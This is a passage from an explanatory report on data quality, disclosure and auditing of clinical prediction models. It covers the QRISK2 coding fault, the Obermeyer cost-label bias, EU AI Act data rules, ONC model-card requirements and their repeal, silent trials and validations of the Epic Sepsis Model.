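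The corrected scores did not show how far wrong each old score had been, because SystmOne calculated them from patients' latest data. A score could have risen because the fault was corrected, because the patient was several years older or because they had a new illness. The letter advised GPs to tell people already taking statins that nobody knew what their correct untreated score would be. To isolate the effect of the fault, TPP would have needed the inputs and the mapping version used for each old score.

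The clean-up lasted until late 2017. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 per affected patient, funded by TPP, to review records and tell patients about any change of plan. If practices had claimed for all 270,000 people, TPP would have paid about £1.8 million. Practices had until 31 October 2017, 16 months after the fix, to start any treatment that patients needed.

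Entering the histories of a few dozen varied patients into the online calculator and comparing the results with SystmOne's automatic scores could have caught the fault years earlier. Suppliers of newer versions have more information. According to NHS Health Check, ClinRisk has given companies that license the formula the list of codes underlying its successor, QRISK3, which come from SNOMED, a more recent medical vocabulary.

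### Predicting cost instead of need

Such a comparison would not have found the problem that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), because the data and the code were working as intended. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex needs. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Cost is easy to find in insurance records and is usually higher for sick people.

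The researchers studied about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm did not use race and predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients with similar levels of illness, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per person each year, partly because they had poorer access to it. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry to the programme, they had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

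The team then trained new models on the same records with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The team also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This label reduced the team's measure of bias by 84% in the manufacturer's national data.

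The improved label counts a condition only if a clinician has diagnosed it, so people with poor access to care may still look healthier than they are. Crisis labels have the same problem if they depend on admission or acceptance by a service. A developer could test for this by training the model on several definitions of crisis and checking whether it flags different groups of patients.

### Incomplete records at a Dutch mental health service

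Sometimes a hospital does not have a reliable record of the outcome. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, a 2026 case study by Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, describes the work of a team at GGzE, a mental health institution in the southern Netherlands. The team used the records of 5,044 patients to build a model that predicts suicide incidents among inpatients within a month. An incident meant a suicide or an attempt with some intention to die.

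The team found two sources that gave different incident counts. Clinicians were supposed to report every incident in a digital system, while the medical director's office kept a separate register of only the severe ones. The team chose the fuller source because it provided more cases to learn from. Clinical experts still thought the totals were too low and suspected that staff had not reported some less severe incidents. Staff may have ignored the protocol, or they may have been unsure whether a patient who harmed herself had intended to die. More complete reporting would fix the first problem but not the second, which is a disagreement about what the label means.

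Searching the free text for missing incidents did not work well because the software could not reliably distinguish actual incidents from other mentions of suicide. Some notes said that a patient was not suicidal, and others contained a template's standard question about suicidality. Reading the notes by hand took three days for a small dataset, which was too slow for a model that the team expected to retrain regularly.

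The inputs had gaps as well. Clinicians expected the most useful information to come from a suicide prevention questionnaire that staff were meant to complete at least once a year, but only 21.95% of cases had a recent one. Clinicians suspected that colleagues often completed it only when they were already worried, so the existence of a questionnaire could itself signal risk. It was missing more often for patients under 18 than for older patients, although the two groups had comparable incident rates. A model that relied on it would have had less information about young people. The team built substitutes from other data in the record.

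Some of the substitutes were crude. For example, the team measured the quality of the therapeutic relationship by counting the main practitioners a patient had during a hospital stay. Many changes of practitioner might well harm the relationship, but a patient can also distrust her only practitioner. The team knew these measures were imperfect, and a clinician who sees "poor therapeutic relationship" as the reason for a score also needs to know this.

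The work also led GGzE to improve its records. The team asked for a tick box for suicide incidents in the institution's new record system and helped design a replacement for the questionnaire. Hummel and colleagues relied on documents and meetings with the development team, and two of them worked at GGzE, so the study is better evidence of what went wrong than of how well the team's solutions worked. The model was still exploratory, and GGzE had not used it in care.

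### What Article 10 and STANDING Together require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage problems like these. The current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts. Providers must have suitable practices for:

- **Origin.** How someone collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection.
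- **Preparation.** Steps such as annotation, labelling, cleaning and combining data.
- **Meaning.** The assumptions behind the data, particularly about what they are supposed to measure.
- **Gaps.** Whether enough suitable data exist, what is missing and how to address it.
- **Bias.** Checks for biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and measures to prevent or reduce them.

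The datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. A provider that trained a crisis model only on Liverpool records would therefore have to consider whether those records suited a clinic in Lisbon.

The duty to state assumptions would have required the cost algorithm's developer to explain why spending was a fair measure of need, the assumption at the center of the algorithm's failure. But Article 10 does not specify how much missing data is too much or which groups a provider must compare. Technical standards are supposed to supply this detail, and a provider that follows a standard officially published for the Act is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers.

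Those standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its work. The standard on data quality was still in development. The duties for AI in medical devices do not start until August 2028, but a team already collecting training data has to guess what the data quality standard will require.

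The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published in 2024 after an international consensus process, are voluntary but more specific to health care. Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for people who compile datasets. They should explain in plain language why and how they collected the data, which groups are present or missing, how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and any known biases. The other 11 are for people who use datasets to build or test models. They should identify groups that a tool could disadvantage, compare its performance across them and report what they find.

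Such documentation should include facts like GGzE's discovery that staff tended to leave its questionnaire blank for patients who did not worry them. Without that information, a later developer who saw only a column of scores might fill the blanks with averages.

### Checking for bias without exposing patients

Privacy rules encourage developers to remove details such as ethnicity, but a developer cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the cost algorithm only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. The algorithm did not use race, so deleting the field would have hidden the bias without reducing it.

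Article 4a of the AI Act, which replaced a narrower rule in Article 10, lets the provider of a high-risk system use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must pseudonymise and secure the sensitive data, restrict and document access, keep other parties from receiving them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the sensitive data.

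The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made this change in July and extended the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. It explains that deployers' actions can also cause bias. For example, a hospital might use a crisis model in a service whose patients differ from those in the training data. The extension permits bias checks but does not require them. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January that any such use of sensitive data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text includes the "strictly necessary" condition.

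The conditions protect patients but will make repeated checks harder. If a provider deletes the ethnicity data after correcting one version of a model, it will need the data again to test the next version. The bar on sharing also seems to prevent a hospital from sending its patients' ethnicity data to the supplier under this permission. The hospital could instead run the supplier's test script and send back only the results for each group. UK data protection law has a separate condition that allows organisations to use data on ethnicity and health to monitor equality of treatment.

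Even with legal permission to use the data, a developer may have too few cases to measure how well a tool works for a small group. Suppose a trust tests a tool on 10,000 patients, 400 of whom belong to one minority group. If 1% of that group have a crisis, there are only four cases. The tool's sensitivity would be 75% if it flagged three of them and 50% if it flagged two, so one patient could change the result from respectable to alarming. A platform that bars counts below 10 would not release these figures at all. Ten similar trusts could pool their results and have about 40 cases, if they recorded ethnicity in the same categories.

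Ethnicity is often missing from the data. The GGzE team considered using it as a predictor but dropped it because so many values were missing. The same gaps would make it hard to check whether the model worked equally well for different ethnic groups. Developers sometimes infer ethnicity from names or postcodes, but errors can hide a real difference between groups or create a false one.

A trust should usually keep ethnicity data for testing, even though some patients will reasonably object to giving a hospital more sensitive information for this purpose. Without the data, patients whom a tool serves badly have no way to show it. The trust can hold the data in a separate table, linked by code, and give access to the people checking the model but not to those building it.

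### TeMLM

Developers still tend to record most of this information in prose, which software cannot easily check. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable alternative called TeMLM, which combines a datasheet for the dataset, a model card and a provenance file based on PROV.

The provenance file records eight types of event: extraction, de-identification, normalisation, labelling, splitting, training, evaluation and release. Each type has a minimum set of fields, which for an extraction are the source system, query, time, filters and a hash of the output. A hospital that cannot share patient notes can publish the event logs, hashes and summary statistics, and keep more detailed records for auditors with permission to see them.

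TeMLM also includes measures that software can recompute for each release. One is completeness, the share of required fields that the developer has filled in. Another looks for near-copies of training notes in the test set:

L(τ) = number of test notes whose closest training note has a similarity of at least τ / number of test notes

If 15 of 1,000 test notes have a similarity of at least 0.5 to some training note, L(0.5) is 1.5%. TeMLM calls for developers to report several thresholds, so that they cannot choose only the one that makes their data look cleanest.

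There is little evidence that TeMLM works. Imanov and colleagues demonstrated it on 498,000 synthetic notes that software had generated from templates, and on no real patient records. They describe the model scores in their example as placeholders that real test runs should replace. The example also gives the same four leakage rates twice, once as percentages of training notes and once as percentages of test notes, which is the kind of inconsistency TeMLM is meant to prevent. The researchers did not measure how much work the system would create for a hospital, or whether it helps reviewers find errors.

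A developer could score 100% for completeness while wrongly describing cost as a measure of need, because the score only checks that the fields are filled in. The event list starts at extraction. It has no separate type for translating one clinical coding system into another, the step where the QRISK2 fault arose, but a hospital could add one. A more convincing trial would plant a mapping error in a real dataset and test whether auditors with the TeMLM files found it faster than auditors with only an ordinary written description.

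## What must be disclosed about a model, and who uses the disclosure?

Information about where a model's data came from helps a hospital only if the developer passes it on and someone at the hospital reads it. Even a long journal article can omit a detail the purchaser needs, and a purchaser can file a complete document without reading it. Developers describe prediction models in four main documents, each for a different reader.

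### Four documents

| Document | Main reader | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research report following TRIPOD+AI | Researchers and journal reviewers | How a team built and tested the model | Voluntary, though journals may ask for it |
| Model card | Hospital purchasers, safety teams and clinicians | A summary of purpose, data, performance and limits | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it |
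| Technical file under the EU AI Act | Regulators and the bodies that certify products | Detailed records of design, data, testing and risk | Binding on providers of high-risk systems |
| Instructions for use under the EU AI Act | Hospitals and other deployers | How to use the system and where it may fail | Binding on providers of high-risk systems |

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist that Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2024 to replace a 2015 version. It covers both regression and machine learning. Researchers who follow it report who was eligible for the study, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing values and how well the model performed. They also give enough detail for someone else to calculate a prediction. The newer items cover fairness, patient involvement and access to code and data. The checklist covers only how a study is reported,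 so a poor study can still meet every item.

Model cards came from general machine learning, where Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of health systems and technology companies, has adapted the idea for hospitals. Its card starts with the intended use, users and patients, followed by warnings. The developer then describes the data, funding and maintenance, and reports test results for usefulness, fairness and safety.

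Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires providers to write the technical file before they put a high-risk system on the market, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin and labelling of the data, dated and signed test reports, the risk management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. Under Article 13, hospitals receive instructions for use, which must cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight and the collection of logs. The provider must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", which gives it some room to leave these results out. The Act does not give hospitals a right to see the technical file. The duties in Articles 11 and 13, like those in Article 10, start in August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

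Each document should treat the definition of "crisis" differently. A research report should give the exact rule, so that another team can apply it to its own records. The technical file should also show how the provider produced and checked the labels. A model card might give the definition in one line, such as "admission or acceptance by a crisis team within 28 days". The instructions should explain what the definition means for the user, for example that a low score does not mean a patient is well, because the model predicts only whether a service will accept her.

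### A card for the Mersey Care model

Someone considering the depression model from the Mersey Care study would probably start with the abstract of Msosa and colleagues' paper. The card below is filled in from that abstract.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict mental health crisis in people with depression |
| Stage | Feasibility study |
| Intended users and action after a flag | **Blank** |
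| Definition of crisis | **Blank** |
| Prediction window | **Blank** |
| Data | Pseudonymised coded entries and clinical notes from one mental health trust |
| Number and characteristics of patients | **Blank** |
| Text processing | CogStack, MedCAT and Bio-YODIE (versions **blank**) |
| Model | LSTM using the 1,000 features a random forest ranked highest |
| Performance on held-out data | Mean AUC 0.810, standard deviation 0.01 |
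| Calibration | **Blank** |
| Threshold, sensitivity and specificity | **Blank** |
| Performance by age, sex and ethnicity | **Blank** |
| External validation | **Blank** |
| Known risks and unsuitable uses | **Blank** |
| Monitoring and updates | **Blank** |

An abstract has room for only a few of these fields, so a hospital would have to look for the rest in the full paper or ask the researchers. Some fields can also reasonably be left blank at this stage. For example, a model that no clinic uses does not need a monitoring plan.

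Other omissions would stop a purchase. Without a threshold and the rate of crisis, a team manager cannot estimate how many patients the tool would flag each week. A clinician also needs calibration results to tell whether a score of 0.2 means a 20% risk. The AUC, the most prominent number in the abstract, does not provide either piece of information.

### Compulsory cards in the United States

For nearly two years, US rules have required much of this information for some tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*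 (2024). Hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes, so few large vendors could do without certification.

ONC issued the HTI-1 rule in January 2024. From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about the tool.

| Subject | Attributes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Who built the tool and who paid for it |
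| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients, users and role in decisions |
| Cautions | 2 | Known risks and unsuitable settings |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Who was included, and whether race is an input |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps taken to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where it happened and who did it |
| Performance | 5 | Results on internal and external data |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone rechecks the tool |
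| Updates | 2 | How often the tool changes |

Vendors also had to analyse and reduce the risks of these tools and publish a summary of how they did so. Their software had to let hospitals record the same attributes for tools from other sources. The rule did not require vendors to carry out external validation. A vendor without external validation results could mark that attribute as unavailable, which is itself useful for a purchaser to know.

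ONC expected hospitals to use the information to choose more accurate tools. It estimated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years.

### Why the government withdrew them

ONC proposed dropping the source attributes and the risk management duty in December 2025, as part of HTI-5, a larger deregulatory rule. The text in the Federal Register (2025) begins with changes in presidential policy. HTI-1 had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, on racial equity and AI safety, and President Trump revoked both in January 2025. A new order required agencies to review actions that hindered American leadership in AI. ONC noted that it had proposed the source attributes before the AI safety order was issued, but acknowledged that the two had similar aims.

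It then gave four practical reasons:

- **Nobody seemed to read the cards.** Vendors said that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute.
- **The benefits had not appeared.** ONC had found no research showing that the cards helped hospitals evaluate AI, and no public evidence that a hospital had removed a deficient tool or tested one locally because of them.
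- **Oversight was uneven.** Certified vendors had to meet the requirements, while other technology companies selling similar tools did not. ONC said its legal powers did not let it treat everyone alike.
- **The work discouraged innovation.** Vendors called the requirements burdensome, and ONC agreed that they worked against its aim of spreading high-quality AI.

Much of this evidence came from the companies that wanted the disclosure requirement removed. ONC cited an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, the record vendors' trade body, for both the lack of readers and the uneven oversight. Vendors are well placed to know what their customers use, but they also bear the cost of writing the cards.

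ONC released its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 proposed, and revises seven others. The cards and the risk management duty were part of a criterion on decision support that ONC revised, so their removal is not counted among the 14. According to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, the Federal Register published the rule on 28 October. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some amendments that start on 1 January 2027. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives 28 December as the date both AI requirements end, so they remain in force until then.

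According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Many tools supplied with record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the nondiscrimination rule would still apply to them.

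HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The cards account for only part of that saving. ONC's earlier estimate of the benefit for sepsis works out at up to $300 million a year, and about a third of that would outweigh all the savings in the new rule. The comparison is rough because the two estimates used different methods, but it shows how much depends on ONC's view that the benefits never came.

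The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, was still evaluating the rule on the day of its release but was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

### The case for keeping them

A large majority of those who commented on the model cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that a clinician on a night shift was never the main reader. The cards are for the hospital staff who decide whether to buy a tool, whether to switch it on and whether it still works as the vendor promised.

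California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made the most detailed reply to ONC's reasons in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026). In August 2022, his office had begun asking hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in commercial algorithms. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the vendor had built the tool, because the vendor treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this changed the bias.

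Bonta argued that if clinicians found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. He called the argument about uneven oversight a "lowest common denominator" theory, since it would relieve some companies of a duty because others don't have it. He also warned that without the cards, hospitals would find it harder to comply with the nondiscrimination rule, under which they are expected to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool uses race, sex, age or disability as an input. Hospitals can get this information directly from a card, so if ONC leaves fairness to the nondiscrimination rule, it is odd to remove one of the easier ways to comply with it.

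He is less convincing when he dismisses the problem of uneven oversight. Suppose a hospital compares a sepsis tool from its record vendor with one from a start-up outside the programme. The vendor's card states that its tool performs worse in patients over 80. The start-up's brochure does not mention age, so its tool may look safer only because the company has disclosed less. Covering both companies would be the better remedy, but ONC said it lacked the authority, so Congress would have to act.

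ONC's treatment of privacy is the opponents' best comparison. The proposal would also have removed all 13 privacy and security criteria. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that most commenters objected and ONC kept the criteria, though the piece is from an investor newsletter that approves of the rule. Providers had said they would have to verify for themselves that the privacy and security features existed, and small and rural providers doubted that they had the bargaining power to get those features into a contract.

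Gayed thinks ONC was right to keep federal rules for security that buyers cannot easily verify and to let the market decide how vendors explain their AI. But hospitals cannot easily verify a vendor's model either, as hospitals in California had said. A small hospital that cannot negotiate for encryption is unlikely to be able to negotiate for details of the training data. A missing security feature can expose every patient's record, while a missing model card leaves a hospital less informed about one tool. That difference might justify a lighter requirement for model cards, but it is a poor reason to have no requirement at all.

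### Did anyone use the cards?

Neither ONC's proposal nor Bonta's letter reports how many people opened a card. Vendors could probably have counted, because record software routinely logs what users open. ONC relied on the absence of public evidence, which means little because whoever held the logs had no duty to publish them.

The cards had also existed for less than 12 months when ONC proposed removing them. A hospital may take longer than that to choose a tool, install it and see whether patients do better, and researchers would then need time to publish. ONC would have had little evidence by December 2025 even if the cards were working well.

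A low count could also mislead. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 clinicians and a five-person committee that approves AI tools. If each member opens the card for a crisis model once and nobody else does, fewer than 0.2% of potential readers have seen it. Yet those five people could use what they read to decide whether the model scores every patient in the service. Testing the opponents' claim would require counts by job and examples of committees that rejected or changed a tool because of a card.

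The opponents have little evidence of this kind either. The hospitals' complaints to Bonta's office came from an inquiry that began more than two years before the cards did, so they show that hospitals needed information, not that the cards provided it. Bonta's letter also cites a March 2025 survey of more than 150 CHAI members, in which about 90% rated transparency in AI as important, but few people would tell a survey that transparency is unimportant. A better sign is that 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, have deployed CHAI's cards. They apparently thought the cards were worth having, though Bonta does not say how they used them.

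More recent evidence also suggests demand from institutions. HHS asked the health sector what it needed on AI, and officials summarised the answers in June 2026. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that respondents wanted support with governance and help evaluating AI tools. Four months later, HHS removed a source of information for such evaluations.

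On this evidence, ONC was probably right that a screen shown during a consultation is a bad place for 31 facts about a model. It had much less reason to conclude that the facts were useless to everyone. It could have dropped the screen but required vendors to give each customer the same information before purchase and after every major update. Vendors would still have had to gather the information, but they would have had less design work, and the people most likely to read it would still have received it.

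Vendors may keep their model cards voluntarily. ONC also planned to drop a criterion on lists of implanted devices, and argued that vendors would be unlikely to remove a feature they had already built and their customers used. That argument is weaker for model cards, because a card needs new information whenever the model changes. A vendor could keep the screen but stop updating it, so that it shows figures for a version no hospital still runs. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require them again with every update, which assumes that hospitals have the leverage and staff to insist.

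### How much do developers disclose?

Studies of published documents suggest that developers leave out much when nobody checks. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (2022), Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues examined 152 articles on machine-learning prediction models and found that the median article met 38.7% of the items in the original TRIPOD checklist. Nearly all described the source of their data, but only about 5% specified the model fully and about 6% reported its performance completely. The articles dated from 2018 and 2019, before TRIPOD+AI, so current practice may be better.

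Record vendors have done no better. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) studied the documents for 12 models from Epic, a large American vendor. They combined 15 reporting guidelines into a list of 220 items, and the median document covered 39% of them. The list was demanding, since 77 of the items appeared in only one guideline, and no sensible card would include all 220. But Epic wrote these documents before HTI-1 required any disclosure, so they suggest what hospitals can expect from a vendor once the duty ends.

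Regulatory review does not guarantee public information. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 characteristics, such as the source of the data and the model's performance. The average score was 3.3, and scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its partners issued guidance on good practice in 2021. More than half of the summaries gave no performance measure. In Europe, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documents for 14 certified radiology products. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%.

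These percentages come from different checklists, so they cannot show whether American devices are better documented than European ones. Most of the FDA-reviewed products interpret images, and few resemble a crisis model. A low score means that a hospital cannot rely on public documents to compare two products. The regulator may still have seen enough, because companies submit confidential files that contain much more. The same gap could persist under the AI Act, with regulators holding a full technical file and hospitals receiving much shorter instructions.

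The studies also measured only whether information was present, so a developer that writes "we assessed fairness" may get the same score as one that reports sensitivity for each ethnic group.

### Where a complete card falls short

A model card can be complete and still contain false claims. Bonta's letter mentions a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a health care AI company over false claims the company made to providers about its products. A hospital that read the same claims on a card would have been worse informed than one with no card, because its confidence would have been misplaced. Detecting false claims requires someone outside the company to test the model or inspect the records behind the figures.

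Even accurate figures describe only the patients the developer tested. A reader who knows the local crisis rate can work out what share of a tool's flags would be correct locally, but cannot tell from the card whether sensitivity would be as high among patients whose nurses write shorter notes or use different codes.

A model card also contains little about what staff will do with a prediction. The developer can warn against harmful uses, but only the clinic knows which use it has chosen. The University of California, San Francisco had a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments, and staff used it to double-book those slots. According to Bonta's letter, they double-booked patients from marginalised groups and those with few resources more often. If a patient expected to miss an appointment turned up, two people were competing for the same slot. The clinic could have used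 the same predictions to offer reminders or transport, with no change in the model's AUC.

Some facts about a tool emerge only once people use it. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, has been piloting AI to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. The developer could not have put this reversal rate on a model card before launch, and the public learned it only because the government had kept records of the decisions and a campaign group sued to obtain them.

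## How is a prediction tool audited before and after it enters care?

A model card reports past tests, usually run on other hospitals' patients. Before clinicians rely on a tool, a hospital needs evidence that it works on the hospital's own patients and live data. Afterwards, the hospital needs enough records to reconstruct what the tool predicted and what staff did about it.

### Tests before use

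Internal validation tests a model on patients like those in the training data, and external validation on patients from elsewhere. Both normally use finished records, which are less messy than live record systems. In a silent test, the hospital runs the model on current patients and stores the predictions where clinicians cannot see them. Staff later compare the predictions with what happened. Because the predictions cannot influence care, patients have the same outcomes they would have had without the tool.

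*The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 before the silent test but 0.50 during it, so clinicians would have received predictions no better than chance if the hospital had gone straight to live use. The team found that the infants' ages and the side of the obstructed kidney were distributed differently in the new data, and that the image format had changed. After the team addressed these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

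A silent test can also expose a badly chosen study population. *DEPLOYR*, which presents software for running models inside a record system, warns that developers sometimes exclude patients using information that isn't available at the time of prediction. For example, a team might leave out patients who moved away within 28 days because their outcomes are missing, but a live tool has to score those patients too.

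The test must include enough patients who have the outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted children's length of stay for 1,052 admissions. Every admission has a length of stay, but crises are rare. If 1% of admissions involved a crisis, a test of that size would include about ten crises, too few to measure sensitivity reliably.

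Some hospitals test prediction models in a fixed sequence. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke's innovation institute in North Carolina tests models on past patients, then, when possible, on more recent patients and patients at its community hospitals. Models that pass go into silent mode. The institute also estimates how many alerts there will be per shift and how long staff will need to evaluate each one. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI tools after development, cites a finding that no formal guidance exists for silent tests. A supplier's claim to have "silently validated" a product could therefore mean anything from a year of comparing scores with outcomes to a week of checking that data arrived.

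### Appraising published tests with PROBAST+AI

A hospital that cannot test a prediction model itself can still judge tests run by others. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for this, 16 about how a model was built and 18 about how it was tested, across four domains. It covers whether the researchers did the work properly, whereas TRIPOD+AI covers what a paper should report.

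| Domain | Example of a question | How a crisis model could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Is the dataset representative? | The team tested only patients with complete records |
| Predictors | Would the inputs be available when the model is used? | One input is a letter that staff write after a crisis |
| Outcome | Did the team determine the outcome without using the inputs? | Missed appointments are an input and also part of the definition of crisis |
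| Analysis | Did the team keep training data out of the test? | Notes about one patient are in both sets |

When an event such as a crisis is rare, developers sometimes train a model on an artificial mix in which half the patients have one. The model's predictions will then average around 50%, even in a service where the true rate is 1%. When judging the analysis, assessors using PROBAST+AI therefore check whether the developers recalibrated the model and whether the test used patients in their real proportions.

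Reviewers also judge whether the study's patients, inputs and outcome match their intended use. A model with a low risk of bias could still be unsuitable for a hospital's community clinics if researchers tested it only on inpatients. A high risk of bias means that the reported performance may be wrong, but it doesn't show that the model is bad. Moons and colleagues say that earlier reviews consistently rated studies of AI prediction models as having a high risk of bias, for faults including small samples, badly handled missing data and overfitting.

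### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals used the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had adequately tested it. Epic, a health-record software vendor, released the model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%).

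| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63, compared with Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Sensitivity | 33% (843 of 2,552 cases) |
| Positive predictive value | 12% (843 of 6,971 flagged hospitalisations) |
| Alert load | 18% of all hospitalisations |
| Cases flagged in which clinicians had not given antibiotics promptly | 183 (7% of cases) |

The last row best shows what the tool could add to ordinary care. Clinicians would have had to assess nearly 7,000 flagged hospitalisations to find 183 cases they were not already treating in time.

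The AUCs differed largely because the two sides defined sepsis differently. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at two o'clock, a score that rises at three is correct but useless, because the doctor has already acted. A later study of 77,000 adults also found that the model appeared accurate if the evaluation included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

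Epic disputed the 2021 study, though the researchers' alert threshold was within the range Epic recommended, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*), and these hospitals treat many of the patients who most need a warning.

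### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version uses gradient boosting, is trained on each hospital's own data and predicts sepsis as defined by standard clinical criteria instead of billing codes.

The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently alongside it. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores that came before a clinician had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests.

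The sepsis tool still produces many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit and had no blood count. The researchers excluded them because the model is unreliable that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the tool caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

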